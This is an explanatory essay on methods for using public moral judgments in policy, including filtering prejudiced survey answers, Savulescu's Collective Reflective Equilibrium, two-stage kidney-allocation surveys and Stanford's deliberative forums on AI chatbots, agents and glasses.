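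The commission was less definite about whether the number of victims may count. The same rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, but the commission adds that "programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". It reconciles the two by pointing out that when programmers write the code, nobody knows who will be in a crash. If the program lowers every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest at that stage, including that of the person it eventually kills. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects people in general but will harm a few who can't be identified beforehand. Lütge contrasts it with shooting down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground, which Germany's constitutional court had ruled out. In that case, the passengers are real people whom the authorities can identify.

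Even so, the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought the answer might differ if several people were already in imminent danger and the only question was how many to save. Its members could not fully agree on this and recommended further study. Lütge's summary, that one can justify reducing the number of casualties, sounds more settled than the report, in which the commission excluded age outright but left partly open whether the number of people may count.

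### Collecting first and then filtering

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane wanted to use the public's judgments but have a principled way to reject some of them. Their method, set out in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (2021), adapts Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their judgments about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together. In CREP, the judgments come from the public, and the people who deliberate on them do not try to settle which theory is correct.

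1. **Collect.** Organisers gather judgments through large surveys and, where feasible, citizens' juries.
2. **Screen.** They look for answers that depend on the order or wording of the questions or on a passing mood, and check that respondents understood the question, had time to think and resemble the population. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do. In surveys, fewer than 45 percent of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90 percent of women who receive that diagnosis do so. Obvious prejudices go at this stage too.
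3. **Test.** Deliberators compare the remaining judgments with several ethical theories and with professional guidelines. A judgment gains weight with each theory that supports it. If most reasonable theories reject it, it drops out, however popular it is.
4. **Deliberate.** A small group that may include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and lay people works out a policy, which then goes through the normal democratic process.

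Savulescu and colleagues give two reasons for favoring policies that several theories support. More people can accept such a policy because they can reach it from different starting points, and it is a safer choice for someone unsure which theory is right. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no "ready recipe" for cases where some theories support a widespread judgment and others reject it.

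They test the method on three preferences from the Moral Machine (for saving more people, the young and women) and on a preference for saving people without disabilities, from a separate survey about intensive care. They use three theories. Kantians hold that everyone has equal dignity and that one person's rights can't be traded for other people's benefit. Utilitarians save whoever will produce the most well-being. Contractualists ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which of the people in danger they would be.

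| Consideration | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Reject | Accept | Accept | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Age | Reject | Accept | Accept, perhaps only for large gaps | Needs more deliberation and research |
| Sex | Reject | Reject | Reject | Excluded, however popular |
| Disability | Reject | Depends on its effect on well-being | Perhaps accept if very severe | Undecided |

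A simple calculation supports the contractualist case for counting lives. Suppose one person is in one lifeboat, five are in another, and a rescuer can reach only one boat. A coin toss gives everyone a one-in-two chance of rescue. If the rescuer always goes to the larger group, someone who does not know which boat they will be in has a five-in-six chance. The public also seems to favor saving the larger group, since 107 of the 109 people in the intensive care survey chose to save five people over one.

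Utilitarians favour the young because they have more life ahead of them. Contractualists would probably do the same, but perhaps not when the difference is small. The survey's respondents favoured the patient who would live longer when the difference was large, but tended to choose a coin toss when it was as small as 40 years against 41. Savulescu and colleagues therefore suggest that a rescuer might save a 10-year-old before an 80-year-old, but toss a coin between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

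All three theories supposedly reject sex as a consideration because men's and women's lives have roughly equal expected value. But women live several years longer than men on average, so a utilitarian who favours the young for their remaining years has some reason to favour women too. Savulescu and colleagues could answer that small differences should not count. They took that limit from the survey, though, so the exclusion of sex would then rest partly on public opinion, when the theories were supposed to justify it whatever the public thought.

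The survey's respondents always favoured the patient without a disability, even when the disability was mild. Whether that is a prejudice depends partly on whether they understood what life with a disability is like. Most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled, and disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives. If the respondents were wrong about this, their preference rests on a factual error of the kind Harsanyi would correct. Savulescu and colleagues still think the most severe conditions, such as permanent unconsciousness, could be relevant.

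Savulescu (2025) returns to these questions in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, this time to discuss how to allocate ventilators in the pandemic. He now sees a strong argument for giving blind, deaf and paralysed patients equal consideration, because they report being as happy as other people once they have adapted. He and Dominic Wilkinson designed a decision procedure that begins with the patient's chance of survival and how long they would need the ventilator, to save the most people. A health service can then choose further steps, such as a lottery. Anyone who disagrees with a value or its place in the order can see it and propose a change. He concedes that when a theory and a public judgment conflict, it is "not exactly clear" how to decide which should give way.

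In June, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026) made a more ambitious claim in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*. They argued that CREP can give a policy more substantive legitimacy than a referendum can, because legitimacy requires "bias-filtered public views" as well as participation. Their example is whether patients' responsibility for their own illness should affect their access to care. A referendum, they argue, gives a coarse answer that hides people's reasons and lets a majority override everyone else, whereas researchers using CREP can ask people when responsibility should matter and why, screen the replies for prejudice, and take account of disagreement.

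That argument treats two differences between CREP and a referendum as one. CREP asks for reasons and conditions, which gives policymakers more information about what people think, and few voters would object to that. It also filters out some of what people think. A detailed survey with no filter would also avoid a referendum's coarse answers, so that advantage does not show that filtering adds legitimacy. The case for filtering depends on whether people whose views are removed have reason to accept it, and a referendum at least counts their votes by a rule they know in advance.

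### Excluding before and screening after

Suppose the hospital network surveys 1,000 people, and 600 choose patient A while 400 choose patient B. Of those who chose A, 250 say they did so because of race. If the network discards those 250 answers, B wins by 400 to 350. Suppose instead that the network had never mentioned race. The same 250 people would have had to decide on other grounds, and perhaps 160 would have chosen A anyway because of the children. A would then win by 510 to 490.

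The results differ because discarding an answer removes the respondent from the count, whereas a pre-filter removes only the consideration. Harsanyi's argument supports the pre-filter, since he wanted to exclude a person's malice but still count their other preferences. If the network used screening, it could get closer to this by asking the 250 people to choose again without the racial information. In a conjoint experiment, researchers can also estimate how much race influenced the choices and leave that influence out of the final rule without discarding anyone's answers. CREP similarly rejects the preference for saving women but keeps the same users' views on numbers.

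If the network uses a pre-filter, outsiders can see from the questionnaire that race is missing, but they can't see why people would have used it. Some respondents might have wanted to favour patients from groups that hospitals had treated badly in the past, and the pre-filter excludes their reasons along with racist ones. Stating the exclusion openly helps. The German commission published and explained its rule, so critics can dispute the reasons, but they can't learn from the rule how many Germans disagree with it.

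Screening leaves better evidence than a pre-filter, provided the network publishes the original answers and its criteria for discarding them. Outsiders can then repeat the count with and without the exclusion. If the network publishes only the final total, screening is more misleading, because anyone who reads the questionnaire will assume that race counted.

The two methods also burden respondents differently. People who see race in a kidney survey may feel insulted, especially if they belong to the group that others are rejecting, and Goodin would worry that the network had officially recognized the prejudice by weighing it. A pre-filter avoids both problems and makes the survey shorter. With screening, people spend time on answers that the network may throw away. The network can warn them in advance, which is fairer, but then some will hide their reasons and the screen will miss those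 reasons.

An organiser could reasonably use a pre-filter for a consideration that is already illegal and whose effect previous surveys have measured. Screening is the better choice where experts disagree about whether to exclude a consideration, because a later panel can restore the answers.

### Whether the experts' choices hold up

Experts disagree about whether to exclude age. The German commission prohibited any use of it, while Savulescu and colleagues consider it potentially relevant and want more research. Whether a survey asks about age would therefore depend on which experts its designer followed. Both groups gave careful reasons, so an organiser cannot defend an exclusion just by saying experts recommended it.

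Experts also have biases. Savulescu and colleagues accept that framing affects philosophers' intuitions too, and warn against replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". They answer that the deliberators in CREP work from the public's judgments instead of their own, and that the group can include lay people and those the policy affects most. This should limit the influence of a philosopher's odd intuition about a case. It does less to limit bias in the screening, because the experts still decide what counts as a prejudice.

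*Respectful Debiasing in Democratic Deliberation*, an article in the journal Bioethics, discusses three ways of handling bias that leave more of the judgement to the public. Organisers can improve the conditions in which people answer and then accept whatever they say. They can tell some people that they may be biased and let them decide whether to reconsider. Or they can survey the public about what counts as bias and apply the public's standards. With the third method, the hospital network could use its respondents' own views to justify excluding race, if most of them thought it wrong to choose by race.

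The choice of theories is a more serious problem for CREP, because it can decide the outcome. The number of lives passes the test by two theories to one. If the deliberators replaced contractualism with a second theory that requires equal chances for everyone, the number of lives would fail by the same margin. Savulescu and colleagues say they used three theories only to keep the illustration simple and a full exercise would use more, but somebody would still have to choose them. Savulescu and colleagues prefer theories that moral philosophers take seriously after decades of criticism, balanced to some extent by what the public believes. This keeps out a theory invented to support a prejudice, but it does not settle how many versions of egalitarianism to include.

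The theories are also not independent of each other. Savulescu and colleagues cite a psychological study in which people's choices behind a veil of ignorance often closely matched utilitarian ones. They treat this as evidence that the two theories agree. But if the theories usually agree anyway, their agreement on a particular case adds little.

The ventilator example shows how flexible the test can be. Savulescu found that the public would rather save a 35-year-old than a 50-year-old even if each would live another 20 years. Utilitarianism gives no reason for that preference, so he added an argument from desert, that the younger patient has had less life so far. That may be a good argument, but the test will not constrain deliberators much if they can keep looking for a theory to support a preference they like and give up early on one they dislike.

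Past experts would also have excluded views that most people now accept. Savulescu and colleagues note that the public once widely believed in the inferiority of women and the superiority of white people, and suggest that careful ethical reasoning helped to overturn such beliefs. But some experts shared those beliefs. Savulescu recalls that into the 1990s some doctors thought Down syndrome made life not worth living, a view that could justify refusing heart surgery to children who had it. If those doctors had screened a survey, they might have discarded as sentimental or uninformed the claim that these children deserved equal treatment.

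He replies that experts can revise or replace their decision procedures. That is an advantage over a moral view that nobody has written down. But somebody has to notice a mistake in the procedure first, which is more likely if people can see the rejected answers and how many people gave them.

The screening step had problems the first time it was used. Savulescu and colleagues require data to be "robust to irrelevant changes in the wording or presentation", and judged that the Moral Machine data probably met this standard because users who saw only pictures gave the same answers as users who read only text. They were also reassured that users' demographic traits had mattered little.

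This shows that pictures did not drive the results, but it does not test the most important feature of the presentation, the limit of two possible answers. When Bigman and Gray added a third answer, the preference for saving women almost disappeared and the preference for saving the young became doubtful. Savulescu and colleagues could argue that adding an answer is a relevant change. If so, we cannot learn from the original data what people think about equal treatment, the option that the German commission recommends and the Kantian view supports.

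A stricter screen would have excluded the preference for saving women before the researchers applied any theory, kept the preference for saving more lives, and required the researchers to ask about age again. So for gender, at least, the experts did not have to overrule the public.

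## Letting respondents decide which considerations count

When Bigman and Gray's survey let people say that gender should not matter, nearly everyone did. An organiser could ask that kind of question first and use respondents' answers to set the pre-filter for the rest of the survey. The hospital network would begin by asking people which facts about a patient should affect who gets a kidney and which should not. It would then ask a second group to choose between patients who differ only in the facts that the first group accepted. If the first group rejected race, the second group would not be told the patients' race.

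*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) makes the philosophical case for this method. It describes a transplant surgeon who got a call at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would receive a dead donor's kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. The surgeon would probably agree that liking a patient is no reason to give them a kidney. People accuse their opponents of ignorance, confusion and prejudice, so they already accept that judgments based on these are bad. Correcting for such errors therefore aims to "help them apply their own standards" and does not impose outside ones.

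A respondent who says that race should not count, but then favours a patient because of race, has little reason to object if the network takes race out. The argument is weaker for someone who sincerely thinks a criminal record should count and finds that most people disagree. That person must accept other people's standards, though at least the matter was decided by a vote and not by a panel. Few people would be in this position on the most objectionable factors. In preliminary surveys by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's team, the vast majority wanted nobody to gain or lose priority for a kidney because of their race, religion, politics, gender, sexual orientation or wealth, or because they received government benefits.

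### From a hundred people's answers to three factors

Freedman and colleagues tried the method in 2016 and 2017. They recruited 100 people through an online task marketplace, paid them 85 cents each, and asked them to imagine a country writing a new policy for allocating kidneys. Each person named four attributes that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the replies into categories.

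| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Health, behavioural (such as diet and drug use) | 53 | 5 | 91% |
| Health, general (such as cancer) | 44 | 9 | 83% |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 | 78% |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Expected future (such as life expectancy after surgery) | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 | 70% |
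| Attitude (such as mental readiness for surgery) | 6 | 0 | 100% |

A category qualified if more people wanted it to count than didn't. All eight categories qualified, but the researchers kept only the three mentioned most often, because mentions dropped sharply after the third, from 44 for general health to 18 for dependents. The second group of respondents therefore never saw criminal record, even though people in the first group who mentioned it had favored counting it by 9 to 4.

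The researchers had to shorten the list, because all eight factors, even with only two values each, would have given every respondent 32,640 pairs to judge. But they ranked the categories by how many people thought of them, not how many would accept them. Expected future had the same 8-to-1 support as age, and nobody objected to attitude, though these counts are too small to prove much. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge the problem with this ranking. They suggest that 30 people might have said yes to criminal record if the survey had asked about it directly, since few people think of crime when asked about health policy.

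The researchers also dropped from the list attributes that the existing American algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility. That makes sense for a project meant to improve the algorithm, but respondents could therefore only add factors to the current policy, not remove any.

The instructions gave age as an example of an attribute, which the researchers acknowledge probably led more people to mention it. They chose age partly because kidney policy already gave it some weight, which seems inconsistent with their decision to discard factors already in use. But the example may not have had much effect. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation, and almost all brought up age without prompting.

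The researchers then turned each category into values that respondents could compare. Age became 30 or 70, general health became skin cancer in remission or no other major problem, and behavioural health became one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, before the patient's diagnosis. The survey therefore used alcohol to represent a category that included answers such as "diet". Freedman and colleagues warn that the results for alcohol might not hold for other behaviour, such as drinking soda.

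In the second stage, 289 new people judged all 28 pairs of patients. They had no say in the list of considerations, so they were held to the standards of a similar group, not literally their own. They chose the young, light-drinking patient with no other illness in 94.0 percent of that patient's comparisons, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with cancer in 6.4 percent. Drinking counted for more than cancer, since a young light drinker who had had cancer was chosen 76.8 percent of the time, compared with 63.2 percent for a young heavy drinker who had not.

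To turn these choices into priorities, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient *i* a score *p* such that:

probability of choosing *i* over *j* = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

The researchers set the top patient's score at 1, and the runner-up scored 0.236, so the model predicts that people would choose the first over the second 1/1.236, or about 81 percent, of the time. In simulations of five years of kidney exchange, the ordinary algorithm found a match for about 62 percent of patients of each type. When the researchers used the scores to break ties, the most favoured type got a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Nearly all of the difference was among patients and donors whose blood types made them hard to match.

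The researchers then replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, and the matches hardly changed. The ranking therefore mattered, but the exact weights produced by 289 people's choices made little difference. This makes the first stage more important than it looks, because the ranking could reflect only the three factors on the list, and two 70-year-old heavy drinkers ranked equally even if one was raising three grandchildren.

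Freedman and colleagues present this work as a proof of concept and do not recommend using their weights. They say a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff.

People supported behavioural factors by 53 to 5, so drinking would appear on almost any list the public wrote. Yet many ethicists object to holding patients responsible for alcohol use, because addiction weakens people's control over their drinking and genes also contribute to disease. Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) review these objections in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* and add that such policies can fall hardest on disadvantaged groups. The two-stage method removes only what people disown, so an organiser who wants drinking off the list has to rely on experts again.

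### Letting researchers add what people forgot

A person who spends nine minutes on a survey, the average in the first stage of the kidney study, will overlook things. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a longer procedure for drawing up the list:

1. **Gather.** Researchers ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators what should and should not influence the decision.
2. **Edit.** They clarify vague answers and merge duplicates. They can also add features that moral philosophers consider relevant and that respondents failed to mention.
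3. **Test.** They show the edited list to new people, who say whether they agree with each feature and whether they would add or remove any. The researchers repeat this as often as necessary.

Experts in this procedure can suggest considerations, whereas those in the Oxford philosophers' method screen answers. The public can then remove any consideration the experts suggested at the next step.

Researchers still have some power to remove considerations when they edit the list. For example, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg wonder whether people care about age only as a sign of how long a patient will live. A researcher who assumed so might merge age with life expectancy. But Savulescu found that people favour the younger of two patients even when both have equally long to live, and respondents couldn't express that preference if the list mentioned only life expectancy. Sinnott-Armstrong and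 Skorburg would test this by varying life expectancy independently of age to see which one people respond to, but they admit that no feasible set of experiments could answer every such question.

The procedure ends with three lists: features people see as relevant, features they see as irrelevant, and features they disagree about. In the team's early results, almost everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list, the chance of success, age, current health and life expectancy were relevant. Most also considered smoking and alcohol or drug abuse relevant. The disputed list included mental health, dependents, and violent and non-violent crime.

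So criminal record, which had passed the simple majority test, is now neither included nor excluded. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not say whether an organiser should include a disputed feature. Including it is more generous to both sides, provided the survey gives people who think it irrelevant a way to ignore it, because leaving it out stops everyone else from using it. The team's website let users flip a coin between two patients. Doing so when the patients differed only in their criminal records would show that the difference did not matter to the user.

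A rejected factor can still affect the result through an accepted one. A postcode, for example, can act as a proxy for race, bringing information about race into the decision even when nobody mentions it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest comparing how often black and white patients who are otherwise alike would get a kidney, and correcting for any gap. The hospital network would therefore have to record patients' race to check that race had no effect.

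Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would also correct for ignorance and confusion. They take the idea from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers could give some people more information than others, measure how much their answers differ, and use the difference to predict what everyone would say if well informed. They call the method, with all its corrections, "artificial improved democracy". But each correction moves the result further from what respondents actually said. As a safeguard, they say the respondents themselves should see the new information as relevant. This works less well for confusion. Someone who gives a factor great weight when it appears with nine others, but little when it appears with three, may be confused or may think that the other facts change its importance, and the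 researchers concede that they would have trouble telling which.

### Separate models for the people affected

Another way to handle disagreement is to have no common list. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with a service that transports donated food, which had to balance equity against efficiency, as when a needy charity is further away than a better-off one. Each person with a stake in the service built a computer model of their own views, and the models voted on their behalf. According to *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), the votes are combined by the Borda rule. Each model ranks the possible recipients and gives more points to those it ranks higher, and the points are added up. With three charities, for instance, a model might give two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third.

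If the hospital network worked this way, participants wouldn't have to agree on whether a burglary should count against a patient, because each person's model could count it or ignore it. Participants in *WeBuildAI* felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and the process made the service's decisions seem fairer to them. But a model can weigh only the facts it receives, so somebody still has to decide whether to include patients' race. If it is included, a prejudiced participant can build a model that favors patients of some races over others.

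People with a stake in the outcome also have a reason to misstate their views. A hospital whose patients have waited a long time might say that waiting time matters most. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) warns that methods for combining preferences are notoriously open to such manipulation. Freedman's online respondents had no such motive, but they also had less reason to think carefully about their answers.

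Researchers who consult the people affected do not always let them choose the factors. In August 2026, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* described a method for learning how stakeholders would trade off the goals of the heart transplant system, such as the share of patients from disadvantaged communities who receive a heart. The researchers had already chosen the goals, with help from clinical experts and earlier studies.

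### Whether people keep to the standards they state

Asking people for their standards is useful only if they apply them. People might give a respectable answer to a general question and then ignore it when they have to choose, as Moral Machine users seem to have done with social status.

The survey by Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues offers some reassurance. They asked 172 British adults whether each of 13 factors should raise a patient's priority for a liver, lower it or make no difference. Of the respondents, 78.6 percent would give priority to patients whom doctors expected to take their medication reliably. Only 24.7 percent would do so for patients with a lower predicted risk of committing crimes, and 21.2 percent for those likely to contribute more to society.

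The researchers then described two patients to half of the sample. An AI system with 90 percent accuracy predicted that one was less likely to take the anti-rejection drugs and so was twice as likely to lose the new liver. 69.8 percent agreed that the other patient should come first. That is nine points lower than for the general question, but with about 86 people in the group, the gap could easily be chance. Most people who accepted the principle were apparently willing to apply it to a specific case. The other half read about a patient whose immune system was likely to attack the liver, and 91.9 percent agreed to put that patient second. People evidently distinguish somewhat between bad luck and bad behaviour, even when the medical result is the same.

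The survey also casts doubt on the 9-to-4 vote for counting criminal record. When Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues asked everyone directly about past crimes, a majority said they were irrelevant. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in country and organ, but it suggests that the few people who think of crime unprompted are not typical, and that asking directly may add "no" answers as well as the "yes" answers Freedman and colleagues expected.

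A study of embryo testing found a larger gap between what people say they want to consider and what they use. Awad, Colombatto and colleagues (2026), in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, randomly split 1,467 American adults into two groups. One group said whether they would test embryos for four attributes if they were having fertility treatment. The other received genetic information about pairs of embryos and had to pick one from each pair. The results appear in the University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*:

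| Attribute | Willing to test for it | Drop in the chance of picking an embryo with a raised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

People were 21 points less willing to test for antisocial behaviour than for heart disease, but once they had information about antisocial behaviour, it affected their choices almost as much as information about heart disease did. A sample of 623 adults in China showed the same pattern.

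These results don't establish that people go against their own standards, because different people answered the two questions. Most were willing to test for every attribute anyway, and someone who refuses a test may still believe that its result should count. The second group also had to choose an embryo with little else to go on, the same design that led Moral Machine users to act on gender.

Edmond Awad, who led both this study and the Moral Machine experiment, describes the pattern as deliberate ignorance, in which people are uneasy about asking for the information but use it once they have it. The pattern can support either side. Julian Savulescu, the senior author, thinks that rules should follow what matters to people when they choose, such as a trait's effect on a child's life, rather than whether the trait is medical. A defender of the two-stage method could answer that people who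 would rather not know something have set their own pre-filter, and that an organiser who shows it to them anyway ignores their wishes. To settle this, researchers would have to show the same people both sets of answers and ask which they stand by.

Choices can also vary from day to day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people the same kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order in which the patients and their features appeared. They analysed answers from 19 people in one study and 52 in another. In easy cases, people made the same choice more than 99 percent of the time. In the larger study's three controversial cases, between 12 and 14 percent of answers went against the person's own usual choice. Five of the 52 people made the same choice every time in all the repeated cases.

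The researchers also trained a statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person on different days agreed about 80 percent of the time, only slightly more than models of different people, which agreed about 74 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from the modelling, since models of an imaginary respondent who followed fixed rules agreed only about 88 percent of the time.

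Carelessness does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. In the controversial cases, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and they wavered most when the two patients seemed about equally deserving to them. Some may have had no preference and, without the option of flipping a coin, picked different patients on different days. A large survey can average out such wavering unless opinion is nearly even, as it was in one case that split 53 to 47. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that nobody should use studies that do not check for changes over time to set policy on such grave matters. The same advice should apply to asking people which factors count, a question Freedman and colleagues asked only once.

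A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the factors people use can change too. It analysed answers from 404 people who judged kidney patients in three to five sessions, using eight factors that the researchers had chosen based on transplant practice and earlier studies. In the two groups that answered repeated cases most consistently, about half of the sample, people tended to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an organiser should use their later answers, or they may have grown tired of comparing 60 pairs of patients at a time, in which case the earlier answers were better. Keswani and colleagues think that nobody can tell which from the choices alone, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

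Researchers did ask for reasons in the 20 interviews, and the replies were hard to fit onto a list of accepted and rejected factors. Some people would count dependents only if they were young children. Others cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Past drinking mattered to some because it might predict how well a patient would look after a new kidney, and to others because they thought it made the patient responsible for the disease. Both groups would vote to put alcohol on the list but would disagree about a patient who had been sober for ten years.

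Most people kept to what they had said, calling the hours a patient could work after the transplant irrelevant and then ignoring them when comparing patients. But while talking, four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a factor was relevant. Two did so about dependents when the interviewer asked them to explain their view. Another had ruled out working hours, then got stuck comparing two patients and realised that being able to work might indicate a better quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". A two-stage survey would have counted that person's first answer towards removing working hours, and would never have shown them the case that changed their mind.

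## Letting people deliberate on vetted material

One person interviewed about kidneys ruled out working hours as a consideration, then reconsidered while talking through a hard case. Deliberative polling gives a whole sample of the public a chance to do the same. The political scientist James Fishkin designed it to find out what people would think about an issue after learning about it and hearing each other's arguments. If the hospital network held a deliberative poll, participants could discuss the burglary or the patients' races as much as they liked. The network would ask outsiders to check the information participants received, but nobody would check participants' reasons.

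### How a deliberative poll works

1. The organisers recruit a random sample of the population and give everyone a questionnaire about a list of proposals, such as "Parents of young children should have priority for a kidney".
2. They send participants briefing material, with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory group whose members hold opposing views checks it beforehand for accuracy and balance.
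3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups. A moderator gives everyone a chance to speak and keeps the group to the agenda.
4. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts, who disagree with one another.
5. Participants answer the questionnaire again, and the organisers compare the two sets of answers.

Defenders of the method argue that good information and a fair hearing for each side improve people's judgment, so organisers have less reason to exclude anything. A respondent who is wrong about skin cancer in remission can read the prognosis or ask a surgeon, then answer again. Someone who wants the burglary to count can argue for it, but must also listen to people who think it irrelevant. A few people may drop a prejudice because they would be embarrassed to defend it aloud, much as Goodin expected of people who decide things together, but the answers of those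 who keep theirs still count.

The case for deliberation is also democratic. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, argues that people affected by a policy have a right to a say in its contents and to understand the reasons for it. Asking respondents to click on one of two patients doesn't give them that say or explain those reasons.

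### Four forums with technology companies

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has held four forums on AI with technology companies.

| Subject | Date | Companies | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | October 2023 | Meta | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States |
| AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user | October 2024 | Meta | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey |
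| AI agents | November 2025 | Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal | 503 in India and the United States |
| AI glasses and other wearable devices | November 2025 | Meta | 580 in India and the United States |

The samples were not strictly random. For the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov used panels that people join voluntarily. It interviewed 16,344 people, about a third of whom were interested, and fewer than one in ten eventually took part. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, consider the results representative of each country because YouGov weighted them by characteristics such as age, gender and education. But people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from others in their country in ways that weighting cannot correct.

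Meta says it develops the materials that forum participants read with the Stanford lab and other outside experts. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, says it designed and ran the 2023 forum. An advisory committee vetted the briefing for that forum, which contained 38 proposals.

The largest shift in 2023 was among Americans, whose opposition to letting chatbots use past conversations without informing the user rose from 35.7 to 51.8 percent. In Spain, the share who wanted chatbots to be humanlike rose almost as much, from 37.7 to 53.7 percent. Participants everywhere were much happier with a chatbot using their past conversations if it told them and let them delete the record.

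The lab repeated the exercise the next year in five countries, with a control group of 1,033 people (*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially if users could control this, and agents that respond to emotional cues. They also became more positive about AI. In Turkey, the share who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose by 11.8 percentage points, to 87.8 percent.

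Six companies joined the forum on agents in 2025. The lab's *People Shaping AI* names the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from two Indian institutions among those who vetted the briefing. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of using them for medical or financial tasks, but less so if the user had to approve the final action.

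The forum on glasses produced larger shifts. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that among the 319 American participants, opposition to glasses that always process their surroundings and start recording on their own rose from 54.7 to 72.7 percent. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7 to 80.4 percent. Another 261 people deliberated in Hindi. Indian participants slightly preferred to have governments decide how people may use the glasses in public, while most American participants wanted people to decide for themselves.

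Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, announced another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies and a broader range of questions. The lab's list of its forums for *Understanding AI Adoption*, a symposium planned for July 2026, included none later than the two from 2025.

The companies have reported few specific consequences of these forums. Meta's clearest example comes from an earlier forum on bullying in virtual reality, which Meta says played a direct role in adding an automatic speech detection tool to public virtual worlds. According to Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*, the company's wearables teams receive briefings on the forum about glasses. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the views expressed at the industry-wide forum underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities, such as security and privacy. Her statement may be true, but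 it doesn't show that the forum changed anything at Cohere.

After criticism of the earlier forums, Meta promised to disclose more about how it used the results, according to the lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. But in its 2026 updates on the forums about agents and glasses, Meta does not name any product it changed because of them.

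### What changes people's minds

A simple comparison of answers before and after a forum can give it too much credit, because opinions also change for other reasons. The Stanford researchers therefore gave both questionnaires to a control group that took no part in the event. Subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change gives a better estimate of the forum's effect:

effect of the forum = change among participants − change in the control group

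The table applies this to five of the larger shifts from 2023, measured as average ratings out of 10.

| Proposal | Country | Participants | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| The same | United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | Spain | +0.90 | +0.20 | +0.70 |
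| A chatbot with an entertaining personality should not answer questions outside its role | Spain | +0.90 | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| The same | United States | +0.58 | +0.30 | +0.28 |

In the last row, American support for keeping entertaining chatbots to their role rose by 15.6 percentage points, one of the largest shifts in the forum. But the control group moved half as far without reading or discussing anything, and the remaining difference could be due to chance, so deliberation may not have caused the shift. Many of the new supporters probably had no view before, since the share answering "don't know" fell from 23.5 to 12.9 percent.

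Chang and colleagues compared the two groups on 36 items in four countries, and 30 of the 144 differences were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven. So the forum changed some opinions, though on most items the evidence of an effect is weak or absent. The comparison is also less reliable than a drug trial, because only 39 percent of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74 percent of the control group completed the second questionnaire. In Germany, the two groups already disagreed on several proposals before the event.

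These figures cannot show whether reading or discussion made the difference, because participants did both and the control group did neither. Researchers would need a third group that received the briefing and answered the questionnaires without meeting anyone. If that group changed as much as the participants did, organisers could save a great deal of money by posting people a booklet instead, though its wording would then matter even more.

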